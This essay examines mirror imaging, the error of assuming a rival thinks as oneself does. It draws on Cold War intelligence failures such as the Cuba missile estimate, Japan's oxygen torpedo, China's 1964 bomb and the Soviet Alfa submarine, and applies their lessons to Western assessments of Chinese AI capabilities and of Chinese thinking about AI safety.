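# Mirror imaging in Western assessments of Chinese AI capabilities and safety thinking

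## What mirror imaging is and how a language barrier feeds it

Mirror imaging is the error of assuming that the people being studied think, design or decide as the observer would. Intelligence analysts use the term mostly for misjudgements of foreign governments and their weapons, but it applies equally to artificial intelligence in China. American and European officials, researchers and journalists have to assess from a distance, often without reading Chinese, how capable Chinese AI systems are, what Chinese leaders and companies intend to do with them, and how seriously anyone there takes the dangers. Where they lack evidence, it is easiest to assume that a Chinese company or government would do what an American one would.

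### How the error arises

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) described mirror imaging as filling gaps in what an analyst knows about the other side by assuming that it will act as the United States would. A typical sign is a sentence that begins "if I were running the Indian Government". The book is based on articles that Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, drawing on experiments in cognitive psychology.

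For some intelligence questions, such as whether a military division is ready for combat, analysts have an agreed method. They know what to count, and better data give a better answer. They have no such method for predicting what a foreign leader will do. They rely instead on a mental model, a set of beliefs about how governments usually behave, which determines which reports look important and what they seem to mean. Heuer argued that analysts usually form a picture first and then select the pieces that fit, rather than assembling the pieces like a jigsaw until a picture appears. Assumptions from the analyst's own country therefore shape the picture early, and later reports can make the analyst more confident in those assumptions without testing them.

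In 1977, for example, American intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many officials, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed it because they thought South Africa had no enemy against whom a bomb would be useful. In 1998 the agencies assumed that fear of American sanctions would restrain India's new government, and they failed to warn of its nuclear tests. Heuer also cites Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, which found that whenever reports of enemy preparations contradicted analysts' beliefs about the enemy's strategy, the analysts kept their beliefs. Ben-Zvi looked only at failures, though, so his study doesn't show how often such beliefs are right.

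Experienced analysts resent the charge of mirror imaging, with some reason. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, addressed their complaint in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. Specialists read a foreign leader's speeches, study his life and question people who have met him, which is usually enough. But Davis thought that, at the limits of their knowledge, the wish for a coherent story leads them to add whatever would make sense to "American-trained rationalists" like themselves. Heuer allowed that an analyst with no insight into the other side may have no alternative to mirror imaging, but he advised putting little confidence in the result.

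### The Cuba estimate of September 1962

On 19 September 1962, the US intelligence agencies approved a joint estimate of the Soviet arms shipments then arriving in Cuba. In its conclusions, preserved in *Telegram 78480 from McCone, September 19*, they judged that Moscow meant the weapons to protect Fidel Castro's communist government from an American attack. They acknowledged that nuclear missiles would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but thought that deploying them would not fit Soviet policy. On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

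Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA board responsible for the estimate, explained the reasoning in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). His analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they asked what Soviet leaders would think worth the risk. Those leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts reasoned that they must know how angry Americans were about a communist government in Cuba. The analysts concluded that the Soviets would expect missiles there to provoke an American military response, and would hold back.

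Kent admitted that the answer was wrong but defended the way his board had reached it. The few reports that in hindsight pointed to missiles had arrived too late. His Soviet specialists had followed the first rule of the trade, to see the world through the other man's eyes. They missed the deployment, he wrote, because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He even felt partly vindicated, since the United States had reacted much as his board expected and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had misread the Americans.

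That defence omits the assumption about what the Soviets must know. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, observed that nothing in Kent's account suggests anyone checked it. The analysts had in effect imagined a decision-maker who was "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor", with an American's feel for American public opinion.

Khrushchev feared that the United States would invade Cuba, a fear the estimators had themselves described. He calculated that missiles already in working order when Washington learned of them would prevent an invasion. The estimate had treated the prospect of American force as his reason to hold back, but it was in fact his reason to go ahead. Accounts of his other motives differ. Davis reports that he thought defying American warnings was safer for his hold on power than refusing his generals, who wanted him to reduce the huge American lead in nuclear weapons.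 Smith, who relies on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, treats the nuclear balance as secondary. Kent guessed two years later that Khrushchev had seen American resolve weaken, whereas Smith says he saw the United States as aggressive.

Mirror imaging does not explain the whole failure. A Hoover Institution essay (2012) adds organisational causes. Three earlier estimates that year had been reassuring, and the drafters would have needed every agency to agree again before changing that assessment. They also put Soviet military personnel in Cuba at about 4,000 when the true figure was 41,900, an error that a better understanding of Soviet thinking would not have corrected. And they argued that Moscow had never placed such weapons in an allied country, although it had briefly stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany in 1959.

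One senior official, CIA director John McCone, did expect the missiles. He reasoned from the anti-aircraft batteries that American intelligence had found in Cuba in late August. *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* quotes him as saying that they "aren't there to protect the cane workers". A cable of 20 September warned that the Soviets might take "an unexpected risk" to gain a bargaining position elsewhere. It reads like McCone's reply to the estimate, although the heading of the State Department's *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20* names him as the recipient. The Hoover Institution essay says that McCone saw Soviet aggression everywhere and was often wrong, so one correct hunch is weak evidence that he understood Khrushchev better than the specialists did.

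### Projecting capability and projecting intent

Kent's analysts never doubted that the Soviets could put missiles in Cuba, but they misjudged whether the Soviets would, because they assumed that Soviet leaders feared what Americans in their position would fear. Projection about capability is an independent mistake, in which analysts assume that a rival cannot build what their own engineers cannot, or that it will build it the same way.

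In June 1940, R. V. Jones, a physicist who had been studying German weapons for the British Air Staff since 1939, ran into the first of these assumptions. He had concluded that the Germans meant to guide night bombers to their targets along radio beams. A leading authority on radio waves said this was impossible because a short-wave beam from Germany would not bend far enough round the earth to reach an aircraft over England. The flight to look for the beams was nearly cancelled because of this objection, and went ahead only on Winston Churchill's personal order. The aircraft found the beams on 21 June. Jones told the story in a 1947 lecture, *Scientific Intelligence*, and added that British experts were repeatedly wrong about German weapons even though they were usually better than the Germans in their own fields. *Review The Mares Nest* quotes a passage in which he put this down to a prejudice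 that whatever "we have not done" must be "impossible or foolish". The assumption that a rival will build it our way is harder to notice. Clark's *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis* describes how American missile experts who insisted on American design approaches delayed a correct assessment of one Soviet rocket for years.

Applying the distinction to AI requires a few terms. The models discussed here are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the program on text, images and code. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Training and running one takes a great deal of computing power, which in practice means specialised chips. The United States restricts the export of these chips to China. Testers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed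 sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release powerful open-weight models. Alignment is the work of getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend.

Outsiders can download an open-weight model and run benchmarks on it without knowing Chinese, so they can test their assumptions about capability, at least for the models that Chinese companies release. Projection about capability persists anyway. The Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from Beijing*, written after a visit in late 2025, listed the adage that China does not innovate among Washington's out-of-date assumptions.

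An American who watches American companies pursue AGI (artificial general intelligence, which would roughly match people across most cognitive tasks) may assume that Beijing has the same goal. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Kyle Chan argued that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry care more about making models efficient, spreading their use and building AI into the physical world. He attributed this partly to government priorities and partly to a shortage of computing power and capital. He also noted that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI. No benchmark measures aims, so anyone who wants to test his reading has to look at what Chinese officials and companies write and do.

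### Assumed difference

An analyst who distrusts mirror imaging can make the opposite error, assumed difference, which is treating the other side as so alien that ordinary motives and engineering logic do not apply to it. Heuer's warning that people in other cultures do not think as Americans do would lead to this error if applied as a blanket rule.

Kent described an intelligence service that set up a team to play the Kremlin's staff and recruited some former Communists for it. The players soon produced flawless Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, but no actual Soviet leader "would have given the time of day" to them. The team had modelled Marxist doctrine rather than the politicians. Kent preferred to start from assumptions that hold for nearly any statesman: he is probably sane, has to discuss decisions with advisers, knows his country's traditional interests, and is reasonably well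 informed. Kent believed that hundreds of estimates had come out right on that basis. The same assumptions failed him over Cuba, which is a reason to check them case by case rather than drop them.

Assumed difference about engineering can make a rival seem indifferent to cost. Clark describes a senior American official who had analysts search for a Soviet programme of missile-killing lasers in orbit, though it would have consumed more resources than the Apollo moon landings had cost the United States. They concluded that there was none. (Clark was writing partly tongue in cheek, according to the editor's note to Brown, in *Another View of S&T Analysis*, a colleague's rejoinder.)

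The evidence so far does not support treating Chinese AI as either identical to Western AI or entirely different from it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory tests advanced models for serious risks using some of the same methods as testers in the United States and Britain. The paper also reports that Chinese developers in general acknowledge such tests for dangerous capabilities but have not systematically adopted them.

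### Three ways a language barrier feeds the error

A language barrier creates gaps in knowledge that mirror imaging then fills. Open-source analysis, which means inferring a rival's beliefs and plans from what it publishes, depends on somebody reading the publications. If nobody has translated a text, readers at home who don't know the language can't use it and may not even know that it exists. Analysts have sometimes made this worse by choice. Clark complained that his colleagues called photographs and intercepted signals "hard" intelligence and foreign literature "soft", even though foreign literature had given them some of their most valuable insights into foreign science. He conceded that the literature took more judgement to evaluate.

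Mistranslation fills the gap with something false. In a speech on 19 September 1939, Hitler referred to the Luftwaffe, the German air force. As Jones explained, the translator mistook this for the word *Waffe*, a weapon, and the speech alarmed Britain because Hitler seemed to have threatened it with a secret weapon. Errors like this can do great damage while they last, but they are the easiest to correct. The BBC had a record of the speech, and anyone who knew German could check the translation against it.

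Even a correct translation can mislead when it is read without its context, because readers usually give the words the meaning they would have at home. One example is "interpretability", the degree to which people can explain why a model produced a given output. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compared Chinese and Western documents and found that Western ones tend to discuss interpretability hopefully, as a tool for governing AI. Chinese writers more often use the term to describe the problem of opaque systems, and the company SenseTime even writes of an "interpretability risk". This difference could easily mislead an English reader into thinking that the Chinese have given up on explaining their models. The paper warns against that reading and notes that China's industry ministry does connect interpretability with new ways of governing AI.

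Context also changes over time. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that a reader could safely take the official term 通用人工智能 to mean "general-purpose AI" in 2017 but not in 2026, because the new Five-Year Plan lists it separately from general-purpose large models. Specialists who meet face to face have the same difficulty. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019, and the work has produced three reports on terminology alone.

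Learning the language removes the first two barriers but only part of the third. In August 1978 the CIA's senior political analyst on Iran judged that the country was not in a revolutionary or even a "pre-revolutionary" situation. Five months later a revolution drove out the shah. The analyst had worked on Iran for more than twenty years, had visited several times, and read and spoke Farsi. Davis recalled that in the years before 1979 he had more than once heard CIA leaders wish for more analysts with that background.

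## Soviet and Chinese weapons that American analysts misjudged

Misjudgements of a rival's weapons are easier to analyse than misjudgements of its intentions, because historians can eventually measure the weapon and the files often show what analysts knew at each date. Three times, in 1940, in 1964 and through most of the 1970s, American specialists concluded that a rival could not have made something it had already made. Most steps in their reasoning were sound, and the faulty step varied from case to case.

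### The Japanese oxygen torpedo

Between the world wars the US Navy sent officers to Japan to learn Japanese, then employed them as intelligence officers in Washington or attachés in Tokyo, so ignorance of the language did not cause the first of these errors. In *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, Pyke (2016) examined their reports, building on the historian Thomas Mahnken's *Uncovering Ways of War*. He found that the attachés had no specialised training in spotting changes in naval technology, and that Japanese officials showed them less and less from the mid-1930s.

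Ordinary torpedoes of the period burned their fuel in compressed air. Air is mostly nitrogen, which takes up space in the tank without burning and leaves a visible trail of bubbles. Pure oxygen avoids both drawbacks but explodes easily. The Japanese navy accepted a working oxygen design in 1933, and the resulting torpedo, the Type 93, reached the fleet in 1935. It was 24 inches across, compared with the conventional 21. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), a US Navy history, gives its range as 22 nautical miles at 35 knots, or 12 at 50 knots. American ships typically fired their torpedoes from within five nautical miles.

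In March 1937 the American naval attaché and his assistant visited Japan's main torpedo school. They asked directly about torpedoes that leave no track and torpedoes wider than 21 inches. Their hosts denied experimenting with trackless torpedoes and said that the wider ones would be too cumbersome for a destroyer, although Japanese destroyers had carried 24-inch torpedoes since the 1920s. The visitors accepted the answers, which matched what they already believed.

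By April 1940 so many sources had mentioned 24-inch torpedoes that the attaché urged Washington to take the reports seriously. That year an informant also described the oxygen torpedo. The Office of Naval Intelligence vouched for the source and passed the information to the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons branch, which dismissed it. According to Cox, the bureau believed that Japan could not have developed a more advanced torpedo than America's and that compressed oxygen was too dangerous to use.

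The second reason had some basis. American and British engineers had experimented with oxygen and essentially given up because of the danger. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Solomons Campaign Unleashing the Assassins Mace* (2009) quotes the historian Richard Aldrich on the bureau's reasoning: neither navy had mastered oxygen, so it was "inconceivable that the Japanese had done so". The bureau was wrong to infer that nobody could do it because its own engineers had stopped. Japanese engineers had explosions too, but they had more reason to persist. Their admirals expected to face a larger American fleet and planned to wear it down with torpedoes, at night, before the main battle, while the US Navy relied on battleships fighting by day.

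According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, Japan abandoned oxygen in 1918 and took it up again after an officer visiting Britain in 1926 overheard that the torpedoes for two new British battleships ran on it. Those torpedoes actually used only air enriched with oxygen. If the story is right, the Japanese succeeded partly because they overestimated a rival, though Pyke dates their experiments from 1924, before the officer's visit.

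In other cases the Americans accepted that Japan had a weapon but assumed that the Japanese would use it as they did. They compared destroyers by counting torpedo tubes, and Puleston's 1941 book *The Armed Forces of the Pacific* gave American destroyers the advantage on that basis. American destroyers carried no spare torpedoes, but most Japanese cruisers and destroyers did, and by 1936 their crews had equipment to reload the tubes in three to five minutes during a battle. The attaché had reported the spares in 1940, but his report had no effect. Analysts also miscounted the tubes on several cruisers. Pyke concludes that Japanese light forces could fire more than twice as many torpedoes in an engagement as the Americans supposed.

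During the fighting around Guadalcanal in 1942, American ships held a steady course while firing their guns because their crews believed they were out of torpedo range. Over the whole war, by Cox's count, the 24-inch Type 93 torpedo sank seven American cruisers and nine destroyers and killed more than 3,100 American sailors. Naval intelligence did not acknowledge the weapon until April 1943. Poor training for night battles added to the trouble caused by this misjudgement. Mahnken (2011), in *Asymmetric Warfare at Sea*, notes that the US Navy had better technology overall, including radar, but still lost all but one of the campaign's major engagements.

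Pyke blames missing information more than prejudice, and his evidence is good. In the 1920s Japanese officials let Americans tour aircraft factories and answered their letters in full, and American reports on Japanese air power were accurate. By the late 1930s Japan had become secretive and the reports were poor. Both sets of reports use condescending language, so condescension cannot explain the decline. But missing information does not excuse the Bureau of Ordnance, which had the information and discarded it. *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (Forest, 2003) summarises a finding by Mahnken that fits that decision better. Mahnken found that intelligence services recognise an innovation more easily when their own forces are exploring the same idea than when those forces have rejected it.

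### China's first nuclear test

There are two main ways to get the explosive material for a nuclear bomb. A reactor can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, or a plant can enrich uranium, which means concentrating a rare form of it called U-235. In the early 1960s the established method of enrichment was gaseous diffusion, which filters a uranium gas through barriers. It was expensive and hard to engineer, and it used a lot of electricity.

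American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014), a collection of declassified papers with commentary, traces how they reached this view. In the spring of 1963, photographs from U-2 spy planes confirmed that China had a reactor at Baotou, in the north. The analysts reasoned that it could not have started up before late 1962. In July 1963, after allowing time to make and extract the plutonium, they forecast that China might test a bomb by early 1964, though most of them privately expected it later.

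The analysts knew that China was also trying to enrich uranium. A 1959 photograph showed a large gaseous diffusion building at Lanzhou, unmistakably of Soviet design. In *The Chinese Test*, a memorandum to the secretary of state, the State Department's intelligence chief later explained why the analysts had discounted it (Hughes, 1964). In 1959 the building had no electric power. In September 1963 it looked complete and ready to run, but they again judged that it was not operating. Most experts also believed that a single building could not enrich uranium far enough for a weapon. They thought China would need a second building or some other process to complete the enrichment, and nobody had found either.

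Because analysts had ruled out Lanzhou, every forecast of the test date depended on plutonium. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed that China was preparing a test site at Lop Nur. The analysts saw that it would be odd to prepare a site without a bomb to test, but they decided that work in such a remote place might take a long time and estimated that the test would probably come after the end of the year. In September the Soviet ambassador said that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts answered that the weight of evidence still pointed to a date after 1964, unless China had "an undiscovered reactor" that gave it another source of plutonium.

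China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. Sound waves and tremors help show how powerful an explosion was but not what fuelled it, so the US Air Force collected windblown fallout. Analysis of the debris revealed enriched uranium. China had also used implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the core until it detonates. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, later called the device "more sophisticated in design" than the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima (quoted in Burr 2000, *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program*).

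Hughes wrote his memorandum on 2 November, when the experts were still trying to reconcile the debris with what they believed about Lanzhou. They assumed that the plant had run for only about a year, and he called the explanations that started from it "feasible but only just feasible". The alternatives looked no better:

- The Soviet Union might have supplied the uranium before the two countries fell out in 1959. Hughes found this difficult to imagine, and China had publicly complained that Moscow refused it even a sample bomb.
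- A second diffusion plant would have needed about 100 megawatts of electricity, which was hard to square with what the Americans knew of the Chinese grid.
- An electromagnetic plant could have escaped notice. The United States had tried that method and given it up as inefficient.
- Gas centrifuges, which separate the uranium by spinning it, seemed too difficult.

Before the end of the month, the Defense Intelligence Agency correctly concluded that the uranium had come from Lanzhou after all. The plant had begun producing weapons-grade material by late 1963. China was also working on centrifuges by the time of the test, though Burr says historians don't yet know whether these contributed anything.

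Mirror imaging played some part in this. Burr notes that Washington expected China to start with plutonium, as earlier nuclear powers had, and Hughes supported his account of enrichment by listing the countries that had chosen gaseous diffusion. But these precedents only reinforced the conclusion. Analysts had reached it by misreading one building seen from above, and someone with no preconceptions about Chinese engineers could have made the same mistake.

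Analysts who judged China's intentions did better. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, both expected a nuclear-armed China to be cautious. But a Defense Department paper of October 1964 predicted that by 1980 any serious conflict with China could kill 100 million Americans. China later built a relatively small missile force meant for deterrence. The State Department also prepared for the possibility that the formal estimate was wrong. On 29 September Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, announced that China might conduct a test in the near future, so American diplomats were prepared when it did.

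American analysts later both underestimated and overestimated China's progress on missiles. American intelligence missed the deployment of China's first medium-range missile in 1966, and in 1968 State Department analysts wrote a paper on why it had been delayed. Analysts also expected China to have intercontinental missiles by the early 1970s, but it did not have an operational one until 1981. Raising every estimate of China to make up for past underestimates would have made the intercontinental missile forecast worse.

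### The Alfa submarine

In 1969 people walking beside the river Neva in Leningrad saw a small, streamlined submarine at an old shipyard. NATO named its class Alfa. Thamm (2007), who later ran the US Navy's analysis of the class, tells the story in *Unravelling a Cold War Mystery*. Naval analysts first took the boat for a diesel submarine because the yard had launched diesel submarines before. Herb Lord, a senior analyst, soon decided that it was nuclear-powered, which made it the smallest nuclear attack submarine in the world. In photographs of the yard, he and his colleagues also noticed a "highly reflective" section of hull, something they had never seen before.

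Lord spent years building an argument from those reflections. Ordinary steel turns dark when it lies outdoors, so the bright sections were probably made of something else. He ruled out aluminium, stainless steel and glass fibre. Of the remaining materials, titanium seemed likelier than special steels. It is stronger than steel, a third lighter and non-magnetic, so a titanium submarine could dive deeper and would be harder to detect. Similar sections appeared at Severodvinsk, a yard in the far north linked to Leningrad by an inland waterway, which suggested a whole class of boats rather than a single experiment. Soviet production of titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal, was rising. In 1971 *Use of Titanium by the Soviet Shipbuilding Industry*, a CIA paper, supported Lord on the crucial point. It judged that the Soviets had learned to shape and weld heavy titanium plates after years of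 work.

Other specialists accepted most of the argument but had doubts about the welding. Air ruins a titanium weld, so the welder has to shield it, usually with argon. The consensus was that the Soviets could weld small aircraft and missile parts in sealed chambers but could not weld huge hull sections in a dirty shipyard. Thamm thinks this doubt was reasonable at the time.

Lord retired after almost eight years of arguing with the Navy, and Thamm took over in 1978. That year the CIA brought together intelligence analysts, metallurgists, naval engineers and submarine designers. The great majority agreed that the shiny objects were submarine parts, and most were certain that they were not made of conventional submarine steel. But many leading metallurgists thought the Soviets probably could not bend and weld thick titanium in a shipyard. One expert cited several dozen published formulae to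 argue that titanium alloys dissolve in sea water. A few participants suspected a hoax using aluminium paint. The meeting settled nothing, which pleased the Navy's submarine builders, who were loyal to Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of its nuclear propulsion programme.

A second panel of outside experts again thought the Soviets probably could not produce such hulls in series. This time Naval Intelligence disagreed and took its case to the vice chief of naval operations, who ordered that the Navy be told. In March 1979, sensors picked up the second Alfa on trials in the Barents Sea, moving underwater at more than 40 knots.

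The metallurgists had the chemistry right, but they wrongly assumed that every shipyard had the same limits as a Western one. The Soviet navy was willing to accept far more expense, delay and failure. The first Alfa took seven or eight years to build instead of the usual one or two, and nearly every report mentioned trouble with the welds. Its reactor failed disastrously during sea trials, but the Soviets carried on with the class.

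Rickover's team applied the same reasoning to the crew. Human sources had reported crews of 15, or of between 18 and 45. The team held that so few people could not operate a nuclear submarine and that automating its vital controls would be irresponsible, so the Navy set the reports aside for a time. Yet some Western navies had already automated submarines successfully, and the Soviets could have automated theirs even if doing so was irresponsible. In 1981 an observer saw workers lower a sphere into an Alfa. Thamm recognised it as a West German design for a capsule that carries the whole crew to the surface, and a Navy engineer calculated that it would hold 37 to 39 men.

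American naval analysts also had a theory about Russians, which they summed up in the proverb "better is the enemy of good enough". It reportedly hung on a plaque in the office of Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who had led the Soviet navy since 1956. The analysts believed that Soviet designers, working in a society that punished failure, improved proven models in small steps and would never put into production a submarine that combined an untried hull material, a new kind of reactor and extensive automation. This was assumed difference, and it was based on how Soviet submarines really had developed for years, but the analysts turned a tendency into a rule. A related belief, that the Soviets cared little for human life, did not fit with the rescue sphere. The stereotype and projection reinforced each other, since projection led people to think that nobody could weld the hull, and the stereotype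 led them to think that no Soviet designer would dare try. Even Thamm, who helped to correct the mistake, opens his account by calling the proverb "true to the Russian heart".

He is also an advocate for the side that won, and some of the doubters had a better case than he allows. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1989) points out that the second Alfa did not enter active service until 1979, so for most of the 1970s the first must have looked like a one-off prototype. The submarine was also less dangerous than its speed suggested, because it was very noisy. The Christian Science Monitor's *The contest for undersea supremacy* reports that American listening devices in Bermuda apparently tracked one in the Norwegian Sea in 1980.

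In January 1979 the commander of the Naval Sea Systems Command wrote that intelligence on the Alfa submarine had saved the Navy $325 million in new torpedo designs, presumably because torpedoes planned without that intelligence could not have caught the submarine or reached its depth. Thamm reports the letter but does not say how the commander arrived at the figure.

### Remembered failures and missing evidence

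These three failures don't show how often American analysts were wrong, and historians have more reason to write about a surprise than about a forecast that came true. In *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, a CIA-published review of the agency's Cold War record, Clarence Smith (not the Smith who criticised Kent's Cuba estimate) judged that American intelligence answered most of the critical questions about Soviet systems. In the 1950s, for example, U-2 photographs disproved the fear that the Soviets had pulled ahead in long-range bombers.

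Smith also describes a dispute over a Soviet missile called the SS-8, which began flight tests in 1961. Defense Department analysts thought it must be very large, partly because Khrushchev had said he had a missile for very large bombs. CIA analysts kept finding signs that it was small. Two panels of outside scientists concluded that it was small, and the Soviets settled the dispute when they showed the missile in a parade in November 1964. Outside experts helped analysts judge the SS-8 but hindered them on the Alfa. One likely reason is that the SS-8 panels examined measurements of the missile in flight, while the Alfa panels had to judge what a foreign shipyard could do. Anyone assessing whether a Chinese company could have built a particular AI model has a similar choice between testing the model and asking Western engineers whether it is possible.

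Smith relied partly on inference and personal insight, because most of the technical reports were still secret, and he plainly admires what the CIA achieved. His review does not count right and wrong judgements, and such a count would be hard to make. The Alfa, for example, was a success for the CIA's analysts but a failure for the Navy's engineers. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton professor who commented on the paper, was more critical of the agencies. He argued that they had assumed the earth's crust under the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk carries shock waves in the same way as the crust under the American site in Nevada, and had refused to believe seismologists who showed that it does not. As a result, he said, the Reagan administration falsely accused the Soviet Union of testing bombs above the agreed limit of 150 kilotons.

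The record from before 1941 is mixed as well. Pyke found that the attachés who misjudged Japanese torpedoes reported excellently on Japan's oil, shipbuilding and industry, which he thinks mattered more to the outcome of the war. According to Forest's summary, Mahnken credits American observers of Japanese landings in China with influencing the design of American landing craft. The US Navy also overestimated Japan when it ordered six large cruisers to counter a Japanese class that did not exist. The Japanese navy then ordered large cruisers in response.

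A shortage of evidence would have produced some of these errors without any projection. It explains most of the Chinese case, because nobody could see inside the building at Lanzhou, but much less of the other two. The Bureau of Ordnance had a description from a source that Naval Intelligence trusted, and the US Navy had years of photographs of the Alfa's hull sections as well as the CIA's paper on titanium. In both cases specialists rejected the evidence because they thought it described something impossible. Analysts who only lack data change their estimate when better data arrive, but if they reject the new data as impossible, collecting more of the same may not help until someone asks why they think so. A large enough body of evidence can still change their minds. To settle the argument over the Alfa, Thamm and his colleagues at the CIA screened several thousand reports for information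 about titanium.

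## What reading Russian changed in the Cold War

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union had built more than 500 attack submarines. German submarines had nearly cut Britain off from its supplies in both world wars, and the US Navy's planners and the Office of Naval Intelligence thought the Soviet submarines were meant for a third Battle of the Atlantic, in which they would sink the ships carrying American troops and equipment to Europe. A few analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research institute that works for the Navy, disagreed. They had been reading what Soviet officers published, and by 1973 they had concluded that the Soviet navy would spend a war mainly protecting its own missile submarines, close to home.

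Dismukes (2018), one of the participants, told the story in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a lecture to CNA staff, as a Greek tragedy in which his colleagues were right and nobody listened. *Sea power rivalry* (Huckabey, 2018), a doctoral thesis that draws on declassified estimates and interviews, supports the outline of his account. But it also shows that the analysts disagreed with each other more than he suggests, and that parts of the government reached the same view before the Navy did.

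### Why the Navy expected an attack on shipping

CNA first reported in 1970 that the Soviets gave a low priority to attacking Atlantic shipping, and it then had to explain what all their submarines were for. The Soviet Union kept part of its nuclear arsenal on submarines whose missiles could reach almost anywhere in the United States. In 1973 CNA answered that most of the other warships would probably guard these missile submarines in defended waters, or "bastions", in the Arctic and in the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan.

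Navy planners thought that no competent admiral would hold his main forces back like this. Dismukes sums up their reaction as "We would never do it. Why would the Soviets?" He admits that this is a composite with some poetic licence, but senior officers have described the same assumption. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Navy had assumed "everybody looks like me" (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005, *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*).

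American experience made this an easy mistake. The US Navy's missile submarines were quiet enough to hide in the open ocean without an escort, so American officers had never needed to commit a fleet to protecting them. Soviet submarines were noisier, and Soviet authors often cited the world wars as proof that a submarine could not survive by stealth alone.

Ward (2024), in *Out of the Blue*, blames British and American intelligence methods. Satellites and underwater microphones gave analysts excellent data on how many ships the Soviets had and where they were. Analysts had little evidence of what the ships were for and often dismissed it as propaganda, so they inferred each ship's purpose from what a Western navy would do with a similar one.

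The Navy had other reasons for its view besides projection. Dismukes concedes that planners prefer to prepare for a more dangerous enemy than the one intelligence describes. The Navy also had to win money from Congress, and an aggressive Soviet fleet was a better argument for new ships than a defensive one. Huckabey concludes that the Navy never had much incentive to describe the threat very accurately.

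### What the analysts saw in Gorshkov's articles

Between February 1972 and February 1973, the Soviet navy's monthly journal, *Morskoi sbornik*, published 11 articles under the name of Admiral Gorshkov, the navy's commander. They ran to more than 54,000 words, much of it about the naval history of Russia and its rivals. James McConnell, a CNA analyst who had spent twenty years studying the Soviet Union, inferred from them that Gorshkov would keep his missile submarines in reserve, although Gorshkov never wrote this explicitly.

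McConnell's method depended on Soviet censorship. Because censors checked everything that appeared in public, officials tended to repeat the same formulas, and a small departure from one could mean that policy had changed. In 1966, for example, the Soviet defence minister gave missile submarines two tasks, to deter an aggressor in peacetime and to defeat him in war. Five years later his successor mentioned deterrence but not decisively defeating the enemy. McConnell took the omission as a sign that the submarines would no longer fire all their missiles at the start of a war.

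Soviet officers also used history to discuss subjects they could not argue about openly, because the Communist Party controlled military doctrine. According to Dismukes, every Soviet naval historian for forty years had condemned Admiral Jellicoe, the British commander who kept his fleet in harbour for most of the First World War. Gorshkov now wrote that Jellicoe had been right. McConnell thought Gorshkov was really defending his own reserve of missile submarines, which would survive the main fighting and give the Soviet Union something to bargain with when the war ended.

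This would have been weak evidence if Soviet submarines had needed to approach the American coast to attack. The older ones did, because their missiles had a range of only 1,600 nautical miles. But in late 1972 the Soviets tested a missile with a range of 4,200, enough to hit much of the United States from Arctic waters, and they were building a larger class of submarine to carry it. American intelligence knew about both, so McConnell could check that the strategy he had found in the texts was at least possible.

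McConnell wrote that no single item was convincing and that even taken together they called for "considerable reserve." His colleagues were even less sure what Gorshkov was doing, and in 1974 CNA published his study together with two others that disagreed with it. McConnell believed Gorshkov's articles explained a policy that Soviet leaders had already adopted. Robert Weinland thought Gorshkov was trying to protect the navy during a review of Soviet policy, at a time when arms talks were limiting it. Michael MccGwire, a former British naval intelligence officer, also read the articles as one side of an internal argument. Robert Herrick, who had argued in a 1968 book that Soviet naval strategy was defensive, now suspected Gorshkov of lobbying for a more offensive one.

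In 1975 the four men summarised their views in the journal *Survival* and acknowledged that the evidence to settle the matter had not yet appeared. Huckabey notes that McConnell and MccGwire, who disagreed about almost every detail of the articles, essentially agreed that the missile submarines would stay in reserve. Readers of official texts today may have the same trouble telling whether the writer is announcing a policy or asking for one.

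Sceptics also asked why the Soviets would print their war plans in a magazine. Norman Polmar, an American naval writer, had a good answer to the suspicion that the articles were meant to deceive the West. Soviet officers learned their profession from *Morskoi sbornik*, so false doctrine in it would have confused them too.

### Two words for defence

Translators render two Russian words, *zashchita* and *oborona*, as "defence". According to Dismukes, Soviet writers used *zashchita* to mean fighting and winning a war, and *oborona* to mean achieving the war's political aims. The land-based missiles belonged to *zashchita*, whose tasks the General Staff assigned. The navy's missiles belonged to *oborona*, whose tasks came from the Defence Council, the highest political body concerned with defence. This fitted the idea that the Soviet Union would hold the navy's missiles back for bargaining.

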